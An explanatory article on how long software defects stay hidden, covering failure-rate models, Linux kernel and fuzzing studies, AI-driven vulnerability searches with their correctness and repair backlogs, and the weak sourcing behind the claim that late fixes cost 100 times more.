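The mean wait is 1 divided by the rate. If the accountant's checks caught every double payment, the wait for the second defect would fall from 5,000 days to 500. If any factor is zero, the defect never surfaces.

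*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, uses the same idea to predict how often a program will fail. It treats a defect as the set of inputs that activate it, and the defect's failure rate λ is the chance per unit of time that one of these inputs occurs. If people keep using the program in the same way, λ stays constant, and the probability that the defect has not yet caused a failure after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). With the discovery rates in the table, the voucher defect has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying hidden for a week, while the double payment has a 48 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years.

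Bishop and Bloomfield also consider systems in which engineers need several failures before they can identify the fault. If they need ten, the fault lasts about ten times as long as if they needed only one, much as if people recognised only one failure in ten.

The rate at which defects surface changes when use changes. Bishop and Bloomfield expect a burst of failures whenever users start using a new part of the program, because earlier use has removed none of the defects there. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (1995), Chillarege and Bassin followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions that turned faults into failures changed over that period.

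### How rarely most faults cause failures

The best-known measurements of failure rates come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. It groups the faults by how often each caused a failure for an average user.

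| Mean time between failures from one fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of the failures that users experience |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column gives each group's relative number of failures, which is its share of faults divided by its mean time between failures. The most active group has about one-eightieth as many faults as the least active group but causes 38 times as many failures. The nine products were very similar, with 31 to 34 percent of faults in the 5,000-year group.

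People can observe a failure that happens once in 5,000 years because many customers run the same program. If every failure led to a discovery and all customers used the program in the same way, then under Adams's distribution a single customer would discover fewer than 1 percent of the faults in the first year. A thousand customers together would discover 55 percent in that year, 69 percent within two years and 95 percent within ten.

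A payroll system that only one company runs is like a product with a single customer, although heavy use would partly make up for the lack of other customers.

Adams could count only faults that had caused at least one failure, so his distribution probably underrepresents the rarest ones. The estimated rates in the 5,000-year group must also be rough, because each of those faults can have produced only a few reports.

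### Defects that cannot fail yet

Unlike Adams's faults, which could all cause failures, however rarely, some defects cannot cause a noticeable failure until something else changes. Bursey and colleagues found that 68 percent of the 559 Linux kernel bugs they studied had gone through a period when Syzbot, Google's automatic tester for the kernel, could not have found them. They also identified what eventually made each bug findable.

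| What made the bug findable | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because Syzbot could find it from the start | 178 | 32% |
| New instructions that told Syzbot how to call a kernel function | 127 | 23% |
| Another change to the kernel | 118 | 21% |
| Removal of a more common bug that was in the way | 79 | 14% |
| Another change to the testing program | 55 | 10% |
| A new or improved error detector inside the kernel | 2 | 0.4% |

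Syzbot can only run code that it has instructions for calling, so new instructions can help it reach hidden bugs. One bug can also hide another, usually by crashing the program before it reaches the second. In KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, a common bug made a much rarer one almost impossible to reach. Developers fixed the common bug on 28 May 2021, and Syzbot found the rare one three months later.

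Changes elsewhere in the kernel are the hardest to foresee. A driver for Thrustmaster joysticks used a memory address without checking that it was still valid. The address usually still pointed into memory that was in use, so Syzbot did not detect the bug. Then a developer changed how Btrfs, a file system, compresses small items to save memory. The driver's old address happened to point into one of these items and lay outside the valid range after compression. Bursey and colleagues consider it difficult to find bugs sooner when their discovery depends on another kernel change or on the removal of another bug. These bugs make up 35 percent of the total.

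The time Syzbot took to find a bug once it became reachable was almost unrelated to how long the bug had been out of reach. It depended partly on how often the tests ran the code around the bug. Syzbot took an average of 39 days to find reachable bugs in the kernel's small central directory, which most tests pass through, and about 85 to 100 days in drivers, file systems and networking.

These times are probably too short. The researchers started with 1,159 bugs but had to drop many that they could not reproduce within 30 minutes, mostly bugs that depend on precise timing.

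A study of artificial defects suggests that later changes also expose hidden mistakes in ordinary application code. In *Latent Mutants*, Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025) used a tool to make 131,308 small changes, called mutants, to the code of 13 open-source Java projects. A mutant might replace "less than" with "less than or equal to". The projects' own tests caught about two-thirds of the mutants, but another 14,747 went undetected even though the tests ran the changed code.

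The tests missed only 6 percent of the mutants in which the tool had reversed a condition, but 37 percent of those in which it had shifted a condition's boundary. Reversing "less than 100" changes the outcome for every number, while replacing it with "less than or equal to 100" changes the outcome only for exactly 100. A line with the second mistake can run thousands of times without receiving that value.

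The researchers then carried the surviving mutants forward into later versions of each project and reran the tests whenever developers changed the file. For 10,383 mutants they could determine what happened within a year:

- Tests exposed 364 of them (3.5 percent).
- Another 5,056 (48.7 percent) were still undetected.
- Developers had deleted or overwritten the remaining 4,963 (47.8 percent) before any test exposed them.

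The exposed mutants lasted an average of 104 days, but half lasted no more than 51. In 92 percent of all these cases, nobody had changed the mutated line, so a change in other code or in the tests must have exposed the mutant. As with the joystick driver, developers exposed the mistake while working on something else.

A defect can also disappear without anyone discovering it, as happened with the mutants that developers overwrote. The 48 percent figure is not typical of every project, because one project, JacksonCore, supplied almost half of the overwritten mutants.

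The 3.5 percent is a poor estimate of the share of real defects that people find in a year. Some mutants do not change the program's behaviour, so no test could expose them. The study also had no users who might have complained about defects.

### Failures that nobody recognises

A defect can cause failures for years if nobody who sees them recognises them as failures. Engineers who run large online services use the term gray failure for a fault that harms users while the monitoring shows a healthy system. It happens when the monitoring does not measure what users experience.

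Suppose a photo service checks every ten seconds whether each of its servers is running. One server always responds promptly, but a defect makes it lose one upload in 200. The monitoring shows no problem, and a user whose photo is missing probably blames the phone or the connection and tries again. The second attempt almost always works, so few people complain. The faulty code runs constantly and the trigger is common, but the defect stays hidden because the probability of recognition is close to zero. To find it, the company would have to upload test photos and check that it can retrieve them, since the server would pass more frequent checks too.

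Kernel developers face the same problem with memory errors. A program that uses memory after releasing it often carries on with no obvious fault. To turn these errors into crashes, developers build detectors called sanitizers into test versions of the kernel. Sanitizers helped to find 43 percent of the bugs that Bursey and colleagues studied. They revealed only two of the bugs in the table because most sanitizers were already in place when Syzbot began. Developers later added KMSAN, which detects the use of memory before any data has been written to it. Its addition exposed four of the eight KMSAN bugs that the researchers examined separately.

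Bugs that fail visibly also tend to have shorter lifetimes. In Qu's kernel data, memory leaks had a median lifetime of 1.4 years, compared with 0.7 years for null-pointer errors, in which the program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing. A null-pointer error usually causes a crash at once, whereas a leak may go unnoticed for months, until the machine runs short of memory.

The netfilter leak that lasted from 2006 to 2025 was hard to trigger and hard to recognise. The developer who fixed it reported that reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running one particular test in a loop. The leak eventually made the kernel wait forever while shutting down an isolated network, such as a container's (a container is a self-contained package for running a program). An administrator who saw this would have had little reason to suspect the code that lists network connections, where the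 mistake was.

### Race conditions

A race condition is a defect in which the result depends on the order in which two activities happen to run. The double payment in the shop is an example:

1. Employee A approves a refund, and the program checks that nobody has paid it yet.
2. Employee B approves the same refund a few milliseconds later, and the program makes the same check. Because A's payment is not yet on record, this check also succeeds.
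3. The program pays A's refund and records it.
4. The program pays B's refund and records it.

If B clicks a second later, the program finds A's payment on record and rejects B's approval. The input is the same in both cases, so a tester who approves the refund twice at normal speed sees correct behaviour every time.

Race conditions have the longest average lifetime of the bug types Qu compared. The 1,188 in her data lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for all kernel bugs. The medians were 2.6 and 0.7 years. She explains that the timing needed to trigger a race may occur only once in a million executions. At that rate, a test that runs the code 1,000 times a day would take 1,000 days on average to trigger the failure. Sanitizers help less with races than with memory errors, because the race sanitizer can report only races that occur while it is monitoring.

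Races are also harder to recognise and repair. A developer who receives a report of a double payment and tries the same steps will probably see nothing wrong, and may dismiss the report. Qu measured the time until the fix, so her figures include any years between the first unexplained failure and the repair. She also classified bugs by keywords in developers' messages, so some of her race conditions may be theoretical ones that nobody had seen cause a failure.

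Defects that depend on timing do not always stay hidden for long. Deadlocks, in which two activities each wait for the other to finish, often depend on timing, yet in Qu's data they lasted only 2.2 years on average, with a median of 0.8 years, possibly because a frozen machine is hard to overlook. Frequent use can also expose a defect quickly even if its trigger is rare. Syzbot found one race in the kernel's futex code, which programs use to coordinate their activities, 13 days after a developer introduced it.

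### Why the discovery rate falls with age

If each defect has its own constant discovery rate, people tend to find those with high rates first. The remaining defects mostly have low rates, so discoveries become less frequent even though no defect has become harder to find.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute the diminishing returns of testing to the early removal of faults with high failure rates. In their example, a military-style command and control system under test took about 3,700 units of running time to go from the 40th failure to the 50th, and about 17,900, nearly five times as long, to go from the 120th to the 130th. They consistently observed the same pattern in their other work.

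A model with only two groups of defects is enough to reproduce the main features of the kernel lifetimes. Suppose that 55 percent of defects are easy, with a mean lifetime of 0.45 years, and 45 percent are hard, with a mean of 4.12 years. If the rate within each group is constant, the share of all defects that remain after *t* years is

S(*t*) = 0.55 × e^(−*t*/0.45) + 0.45 × e^(−*t*/4.12)

The model is an illustration fitted to the lifetimes of kernel bugs that developers have fixed. It has three adjustable numbers: the share of easy defects and the two means. Three facts about the kernel bugs determine them approximately:

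- About 13.5 percent last more than five years. Almost no easy defects remain by then, so 0.45 × e^(−5/*b*) must equal 0.135, where *b* is the mean for hard defects. This gives a *b* of about 4.15 years.
- The overall mean is 2.1 years. If *a* is the mean for easy defects, 0.55*a* + 0.45 × 4.15 must equal 2.1, which gives an *a* of about 0.42 years.
- The median is 0.7 years. Adjusting the two means slightly, to 0.45 and 4.12, brings the model's median to 0.69.

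Two other figures from the kernel data, which played no part in the fit, provide a modest check.

| | Model | Kernel bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime (fitted) | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Median lifetime (fitted) | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |
| Fixed within 5 years (fitted) | 87% | 86.5% |
| Fixed within 1 year (not fitted) | 59% | 57% |
| Lasting more than 10 years (not fitted) | 4.0% | 4.2% |

In the model, the hazard falls steeply in the first two years and then levels off.

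| Age | Share of defects remaining | Share of these that are hard | Hazard (fixes per 100 defect-years) | Mean further wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 45% | 133 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 58% | 69% | 86 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 41% | 86% | 53 | 3.6 |
| 2 years | 28% | 98% | 29 | 4.0 |
| 5 years | 13% | Nearly 100% | 24 | 4.1 |

Developers fix 89 percent of the easy defects in the first year but only 22 percent of the hard ones, so hard defects make up a larger share of those that remain. The expected wait for a fix is therefore 2.1 years for a new defect, but a further 3.6 years for one that has already lasted a year.

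The good fit does not show that the kernel contains two kinds of bug. An even split, with means of 0.38 and 3.82 years, fits the same three facts equally well. The failure rates of Adams's faults differed by a factor of about 3,000, with no gap dividing them into two groups. The model also leaves out bugs not yet fixed, so the real average for hard defects is probably longer than 4.12 years.

The hazard could also fall because developers focus mostly on new code, so that each defect becomes harder to find as they move on to other work. Sohn and colleagues provide some support for this. The mutants that later tests exposed were mostly in code that developers had written or changed more recently than the code around the mutants that stayed hidden. Both effects probably contribute, but researchers cannot separate them using lifetimes alone, because a mixture of defects with different constant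 rates can produce the same curve as rates that fall with age.

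## How far does deliberate searching shorten the delay?

Deliberate searching can find some defects within days that users might not encounter for years. The evidence mainly concerns crashes, memory errors and security flaws. Little evidence so far shows a similar gain for ordinary mistakes such as a wrong refund.

### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing, the automatic testing that OSS-Fuzz and Syzbot do, exposes defects by running a program far more often than its users do. Suppose one input in a million triggers a defect. A shop that processes 200 refunds a day would wait almost 14 years on average for the first failure. A test machine that tries 1,000 inputs a second would need about 17 minutes, provided its inputs trigger the defect equally often.

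Purely random inputs rarely get far, because most programs reject malformed data at once. Many fuzzers therefore keep track of coverage, meaning which parts of the code have run. Ding and Le Goues describe the procedure that OSS-Fuzz uses:

1. Start with a collection of sample inputs, such as small image files.
2. Pick one and alter it slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number in it.
3. Run the program on the altered input and record which code runs.
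4. If the program crashes or a sanitizer raises an alarm, report the error and save the input.
5. Otherwise, if the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 5 lets the fuzzer build on partial success. When an altered image passes the program's first check, the fuzzer adds it to the collection, and altering it again may produce one that passes the second check.

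Fuzzers find crashes sooner than wrong answers because they can detect a crash without a description of what the program should do. In the refund example, a fuzzer could try millions of yen amounts, and the program would return a hundredth of each without crashing. To expose the mistake, a developer would have to add an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition such as "the refund equals the payment" is false. Only about 7 percent of the OSS-Fuzz bugs in the 2021 study were failed assertions, while more than half were of types that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory.

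### Five days or 324 days

Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz took a median of 5 days to detect a bug. They measured from the end of the range of commits in which the saved input began to fail until OSS-Fuzz filed its report.

| Bugs | Median days to detection |
|---|---|
| All | 5 |
| Flaky | 34 |
| Timeout (the program runs for too long) | 32 |
| Out of memory | 15 |
| Integer overflow (a number too large for its storage space) | 12 |
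| Null-pointer error | 2.5 |
| Memory leak | 1.8 |
| So frequent that they block further testing | 0.6 |

The figures for individual error types exclude flaky and blocking bugs. Timeouts may take longer to find because coverage data often leaves out how many times a loop runs, so the fuzzer gets little guidance toward inputs that slow the program down. OSS-Fuzz, which runs a leak detector during its tests, found memory leaks quickly, slightly sooner than null-pointer errors. In Qu's kernel data, leaks lasted twice as long as null-pointer errors. The programs differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good detector can make up for symptoms that people miss.

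Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, measured how long bugs lasted from introduction to fix. They tried to link each of 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports to the commit that fixed the bug and, using the SZZ algorithm, to the commit that introduced it. They obtained lifespans for 8,048 bugs, fewer than one in five of the reports. Many of the other reports concerned failed builds or had no recorded fix. The median lifespan was 324 days. Developers committed a fix a median of 2 days after the report, so most of a typical lifespan passed before OSS-Fuzz found the bug.

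Both medians can be correct because the studies measure from different starting points. In the refund example, Ding and Le Goues would count from when yen sales began and record 131 days to detection, while Keller and colleagues would count from when the developer merged the function and record a lifespan of 686 days.

Keller and colleagues found that 47 percent of the bugs they could trace had entered the code before OSS-Fuzz filed its first report on the project. The lifespans of these bugs therefore include time when OSS-Fuzz was not yet testing the project.

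Keller and colleagues conclude that OSS-Fuzz has helped to shorten bug lifespans. They found a median lifespan of 303.5 days, 31 percent less than the 438 days Li and Paxson had earlier found for vulnerabilities. Both figures are medians of project medians. The comparison is weak evidence that fuzzing caused the difference, because the two studies cover different projects and OSS-Fuzz classed only 21 percent of its bugs as security-related. A better test would compare crash bugs introduced before and after each project adopted fuzzing, and follow both groups for the same length of time.

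The 5-day median is better evidence of fast discovery, but only for bugs that OSS-Fuzz can trigger and did eventually find.

Keller and colleagues also found some evidence that fuzzing reduces the number of hidden bugs. The rate of new reports fell over time in 95 percent of projects. When they excluded bugs that predated the fuzzing, the rate fell in only 52 percent. This is probably because a fuzzer first finds a backlog of old bugs and then mostly keeps up with new ones.

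### The wait for a repair

Finding a defect sooner shortens its lifetime only if somebody repairs it. In *SoK*, a review of research on kernel bugs, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) measured the time from the first crash Syzbot recorded to the fix for 6,946 bugs. The median was 35 days and the mean 138, and 13 percent of the bugs took more than a year. The yearly median was 471 days in 2017 and 291 in 2018, which they attribute to the backlog of old bugs that Syzbot exposed when it was new, but it has stayed at roughly three weeks since 2019.

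For 3,371 bugs, the researchers could divide this time into stages.

| Stage | Average share of the time |
|---|---|
| First crash to first proposed fix | 51% |
| Revisions of the proposed fix | 4% |
| Other review and acceptance | 11% |
| Merge until Syzbot marks the bug as fixed | 35% |

Bai and colleagues argue that repair is now the bottleneck. Syzbot finds bugs without human help, but people still have to work out the cause, write a fix and review it. The median wait did not shorten over six years, even as search tools improved. Fixes are usually small, with a median of five changed lines in one file, so the hard part is probably understanding the bug and getting somebody's attention. For 27 percent of the bugs, developers had no test that reproduced the crash.

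AI systems did not remove this bottleneck in the researchers' own test. They gave 80 kernel bugs to eleven AI set-ups, including recent coding agents, and none repaired more than five. Two further set-ups were told which files to edit. One repaired none, and the other, which was also given the functions, repaired two. The test was unusually hard because the researchers chose bugs whose first human fix had needed revision, and the systems could not compile their patches to check whether the crash had gone.

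Kernel bugs seem to spend most of their lifetime undiscovered. In the study by Bursey and colleagues, they went undetected for an average of 405 days before Syzbot found them, about three times the mean of 138 days from first crash to fix, although the two figures come from different samples. The claim that repair causes most of the delay is convincing only for bugs that Syzbot has already reported, because it relies on times measured from the first crash.

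The contrast is clearest for data races, which took a median of 15 days from first crash to fix, while the race conditions in Qu's data had a median lifetime of 2.6 years. About a third of the time counted as repair passes after developers have merged the fix.

The sample also leaves out defects that never trigger an alarm and bugs that nobody has fixed, including 364 open Syzbot reports. Leaving out the open reports makes the repair delay look shorter than it is.

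### AI systems that search existing code

An AI system can look for mistakes by reading the code, without waiting for a failure. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search for vulnerabilities in important software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

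Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 91 percent of the 1,752 to be real, and 62 percent to be both real and high or critical.

The update does not include how long the vulnerabilities had existed before the search found them. Some may well be old. Anthropic's list of findings includes flaws in OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, where the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied had lasted more than six years on average. But a search that caught mostly recent mistakes could produce the same totals. To find out, somebody would have to trace each finding to the commit that introduced it. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data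 over the internet, try to do this for every vulnerability they confirm.

### How many reports are correct

The share of correct reports depends heavily on whether one counts defects or vulnerabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the outcome as the project's lead developer:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
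|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scan was 91 percent correct as a search for defects but 11 percent correct as a search for vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

An earlier scan of curl with Mythos did worse. Of the five vulnerabilities it reported, one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. Five reports are too few to establish an error rate.

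Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94 percent of them to be real vulnerabilities. That figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It may not apply to the roughly 30,000 findings that the firms had not reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that seem most serious for review.

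Claude also seems to overrate severity. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed findings while its detailed ledger listed 202, which makes the totals hard to check. The ledger contained 245 withdrawn findings, though a withdrawal does not prove that a finding was false.

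In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details. Anthropic keeps most details secret until maintainers have had time to repair the flaws. Meanwhile, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in the ledger so outsiders can later check that the record hasn't changed. The secrecy protects users but delays independent checks by months.

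### The growing queue of repairs

Maintainers are receiving reports much faster than they are fixing the flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard's figures for 22 May, which can be compared with those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
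| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. The true number of unpatched flaws is somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

The November figures imply that outside firms had confirmed even more findings, about 4,100, that Anthropic had not yet reported to the maintainers. Those defects are no longer latent, but users are no safer, and the defects' lifetimes continue to grow.

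The load falls largely on volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and the company's policy is to agree on a sustainable pace before it sends a project many reports. Stenberg has described curl's experience in several posts. In *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), he recalls that by about March, worthless AI-written reports had given way to what he calls "high quality chaos". These reports are harder to dismiss, so each one takes more of the maintainers' time. The November reports were also very long, and most of the bugs still needed a person to write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, eleven of the 41 real bugs still had no fix.

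Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, recalls that they felt immediate relief and returned to improvements they had been neglecting. Searching uses maintainers' time as well as the money Anthropic spends running the model, because maintainers have to check the findings when they could be doing other work.

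Repairs can keep pace with discoveries when an organisation searches its own code and has staff to fix it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also reports that businesses used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to businesses repairing their own software.

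### Which hidden defects the searches remove

AI searches find some kinds of defect that fuzzing usually misses. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. Of these, 65 were mistakes in reading, writing or reusing memory, which sanitizers can also detect if a test triggers them. Most of the rest were failures to enforce a security rule, such as accepting a forged certificate or allowing access without a valid login, which need not cause a crash. Keller and colleagues found that only 9 percent of OSS-Fuzz bugs were of the same type as a catalogued vulnerability in the same project. They listed faulty access control among the types that fuzzing had not found.

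Stenberg estimates that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the curl project confirmed in 2026. Both people and AI systems found these vulnerabilities, so the proportion does not describe AI searches alone.

One search may leave most hidden flaws in place. The 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla found were more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier, in Firefox 148, with an older Claude model. New code cannot plausibly explain an increase that large, so the first search probably missed most of what the second found, and the second may also have missed many.

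If two searches are independent, their overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the searches found 70 different flaws, leaving about 30. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both searches to find, which is likely when both use similar models.

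Such overlaps occur. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that another company had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Neither source gives the full counts needed for an estimate.

Removing a hidden defect may also prevent few failures. Stenberg notes that AI systems tend to find problems in curl that no user has run into. In Adams's data on IBM products, the least active third of faults caused fewer than 1 percent of failures. Security flaws are an exception, because an attacker can deliberately create conditions that ordinary users almost never meet.

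There is little evidence on how much deliberate searching shortens the delay for ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities and 23 of other bugs, but the maintainers had not yet checked the 23 when Stenberg wrote. An AI system that reads the refund function could in principle notice the division by 100, but it would also need to know that the shop sells in yen and stores yen amounts without a decimal part. Anthropic's totals do not measure how often a search finds such mistakes, because the company was looking for vulnerabilities.

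## Where does the claim that late fixes cost 100 times more come from?

The figure of 100 comes mainly from Barry Boehm, who worked at the American defence contractor TRW in the 1970s. He combined cost figures from four large organisations in one chart, and the data points behind it remain unpublished. A second set of ratios, usually attributed to IBM, comes from notes for a training course.

The claim has been very influential. In his article *Software Engineering Economics*, which has the same title as his 1981 book, Boehm called the rising cost of changes the main economic reason for dividing software projects into phases. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) named the claim the delayed issue effect and asked software engineers whether mistakes in requirements (the description of what a program should do) are cheapest to fix early and most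 expensive to fix in production. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, the median answer was 5 among 16 professional developers and 4 among 30 researchers. In a review with the same title as the study, Wilson (2021) recalls teaching Boehm's curve for more than twenty years before the study changed his mind.

### Boehm's chart

Boehm published the curve in 1976 as one part of a paper that *Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1979) describes as a survey of the state of the art. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), the curve plotted the relative cost of fixing a defect against the successive phases of a project. Most later authors cite the version in the 1981 book.

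Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, reprinted the chart with six phases: requirements, design, code, development test, acceptance test and operation. The horizontal axis shows the phase in which people detected and corrected an error. The vertical axis of the 1981 chart is logarithmic, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart means the cost grows by the same factor at every step. To rise from 1 to 100 over six phases, the cost would have to multiply by about 2.5 at each of the five steps.

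By 1981 the chart had two lines, a steep one for large projects and a flatter one, based on a 1980 paper by Boehm, for smaller projects. *Is the Cost of Change Really Low?*, a chapter in a book about the development method Extreme Programming, says that most readers miss the second line. The logarithmic scale also makes the gap between the lines look smaller than it is. A line that ends at 5 reaches about a third as high as one that ends at 100, although the cost is a twentieth as large.

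The caption in the 1983 article refers to the cost to "fix or change" software, and not every change repairs a defect. If a customer asks for a new feature during acceptance testing, adding it may be expensive even though nobody made a mistake.

### What the four sources measured

Menzies and colleagues looked for citations of the effect and traced nearly all the ones they found to Boehm's 1981 book or his related works. The steep line in the book is based on four sources.

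| Organisation | Source | What is known about the figures |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Michael Fagan | He studied inspections, in which colleagues read a design or program systematically to find errors |
| TRW | Boehm, 1976 | They come from a survey, and the chart marks its median |
| GTE, a telephone company | E. B. Daly, 1977 | They appeared in an article about managing software engineering |
| Bell Labs, a telephone research laboratory | W. E. Stephenson | They appear to come from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system |

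Menzies and colleagues could not tell whether Daly and Boehm meant working time or money. None of the data points are public, so nobody can check how many defects each average covers, how much the costs varied, or whether the defects found late were the same kinds as those found early.

Fagan's study supports early inspection more directly than it supports the curve. As Boehm described it in 1983, inspections saved 23 percent of programmers' time during the coding phase and reduced errors in operation by 38 percent. A team can benefit that much from inspections even if the effort to repair each defect rises only slightly with delay.

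Even the list of sources is uncertain. In 1983 Boehm credited the Bell Labs figures to a 1975 paper by John Musa on software reliability theory, not to Stephenson.

### The wording of 2001

Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put the claim at the top of their list. They wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery "is often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during requirements and design. They had added the word "often" to an earlier version of the list for two reasons:

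- In small, noncritical systems, the ratio is closer to 5 to 1.
- Good architecture can greatly reduce the ratio even in large, critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small, separate parts of the program. Their example is a system called CCPDS-R, which had a million lines of code.

The three-page article cites no measurements for either the 100 or the 5.

The claim also combines the cost of finding a defect with the cost of fixing it. Suppose a test team spends 100 hours on each of two rounds of testing. It finds 50 defects in the first round and 5 in the second, and each defect takes one hour to repair. Finding and fixing a defect then takes an average of 3 hours in the first round and 21 in the second. Late defects appear to cost seven times as much, but only because the same testing time is divided among fewer defects.

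Boehm and Basili compared the cost of repairs after delivery with the cost of repairs during requirements and design, so their ratio does not directly apply to mistakes that developers introduce while writing code. If a developer types a minus sign instead of a plus, nobody could have fixed that mistake during the requirements phase, because it did not exist yet.

### The ratios attributed to IBM

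Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, first published in 1982, gives different ratios: an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman wrote that the numbers were based on actual cost data from large projects. He cited "Implementing Software Inspections", course notes from 1981 by the IBM Systems Sciences Institute.

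Laurent Bossavit, a software developer who checks the evidence for well-known claims in his field, looked into the institute in a note called *Pressman Ratios*. Claude Burrill, who seems to have worked there, described it as an educational organisation within IBM that offered advanced courses to managers and computer professionals. It was based in Los Angeles, was operating by 1967 and had changed its name by 1982. Bossavit concludes that it was a training programme, not a research body.

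No one has found a study behind the ratios. A reader who searched for the course notes told Bossavit that he couldn't find them either. IBM may still have had data, since the notes may have summarised real projects from 1981 or earlier.

The ratios also changed without explanation. *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (Bossavit, writing as Morendil, 2016) quoted the range of 60 to 100 from the fifth edition. A reader who owned the first edition replied that it gave a single figure of 67. The reader, who had worked for the British computer maker ICL, also remembered reports from IBM and others with costs of the same order of magnitude. Bossavit asked to see such reports and promised to correct his writing if necessary.

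Some later authors left out the textbook and presented the ratios as IBM research. Bossavit cites a 2008 article that credits the institute with finding that errors discovered after release cost up to 100 times more than errors discovered during maintenance. That makes little sense, because maintenance happens after release. A 2014 conference paper attributed a 200-to-1 ratio to researchers at the institute in 2009, more than 25 years after the institute had changed its name. The paper cited an IBM white paper, which took its data from a 1988 article by Boehm and a colleague at TRW.

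### How the costs of one missile project became an industry average

Many books and articles reproduce a bar chart of the average cost of fixing a defect. It gives $139 during requirements, $455 during design, $977 during coding, $7,136 during testing and $14,102 during maintenance, which is roughly 1 : 3 : 7 : 50 : 100. They often credit the numbers to Boehm and Basili, whose 2001 article contains no dollar figures. In *Wolverton Ratios*, Bossavit traces how this happened:

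1. In the 1970s, R. O. Lewis compiled costs for the Safeguard anti-missile software, and a tutorial by Wolverton at a computing conference printed them.
2. A later report, *Analysis of IV&V Data*, took two figures from Wolverton. Correcting a design change cost $977 during coding and $7,136 during testing. The report used $195 and $489 for the earlier phases and extrapolated a cost of $14,655 for one further phase.
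3. The software company Cigital published a bar chart with slightly different numbers and apparently was the first to credit them to Boehm and Basili.
4. The seventh edition of Pressman's textbook, published in 2010, used Cigital's chart and called $977 the industry average cost of correcting a defect during coding.

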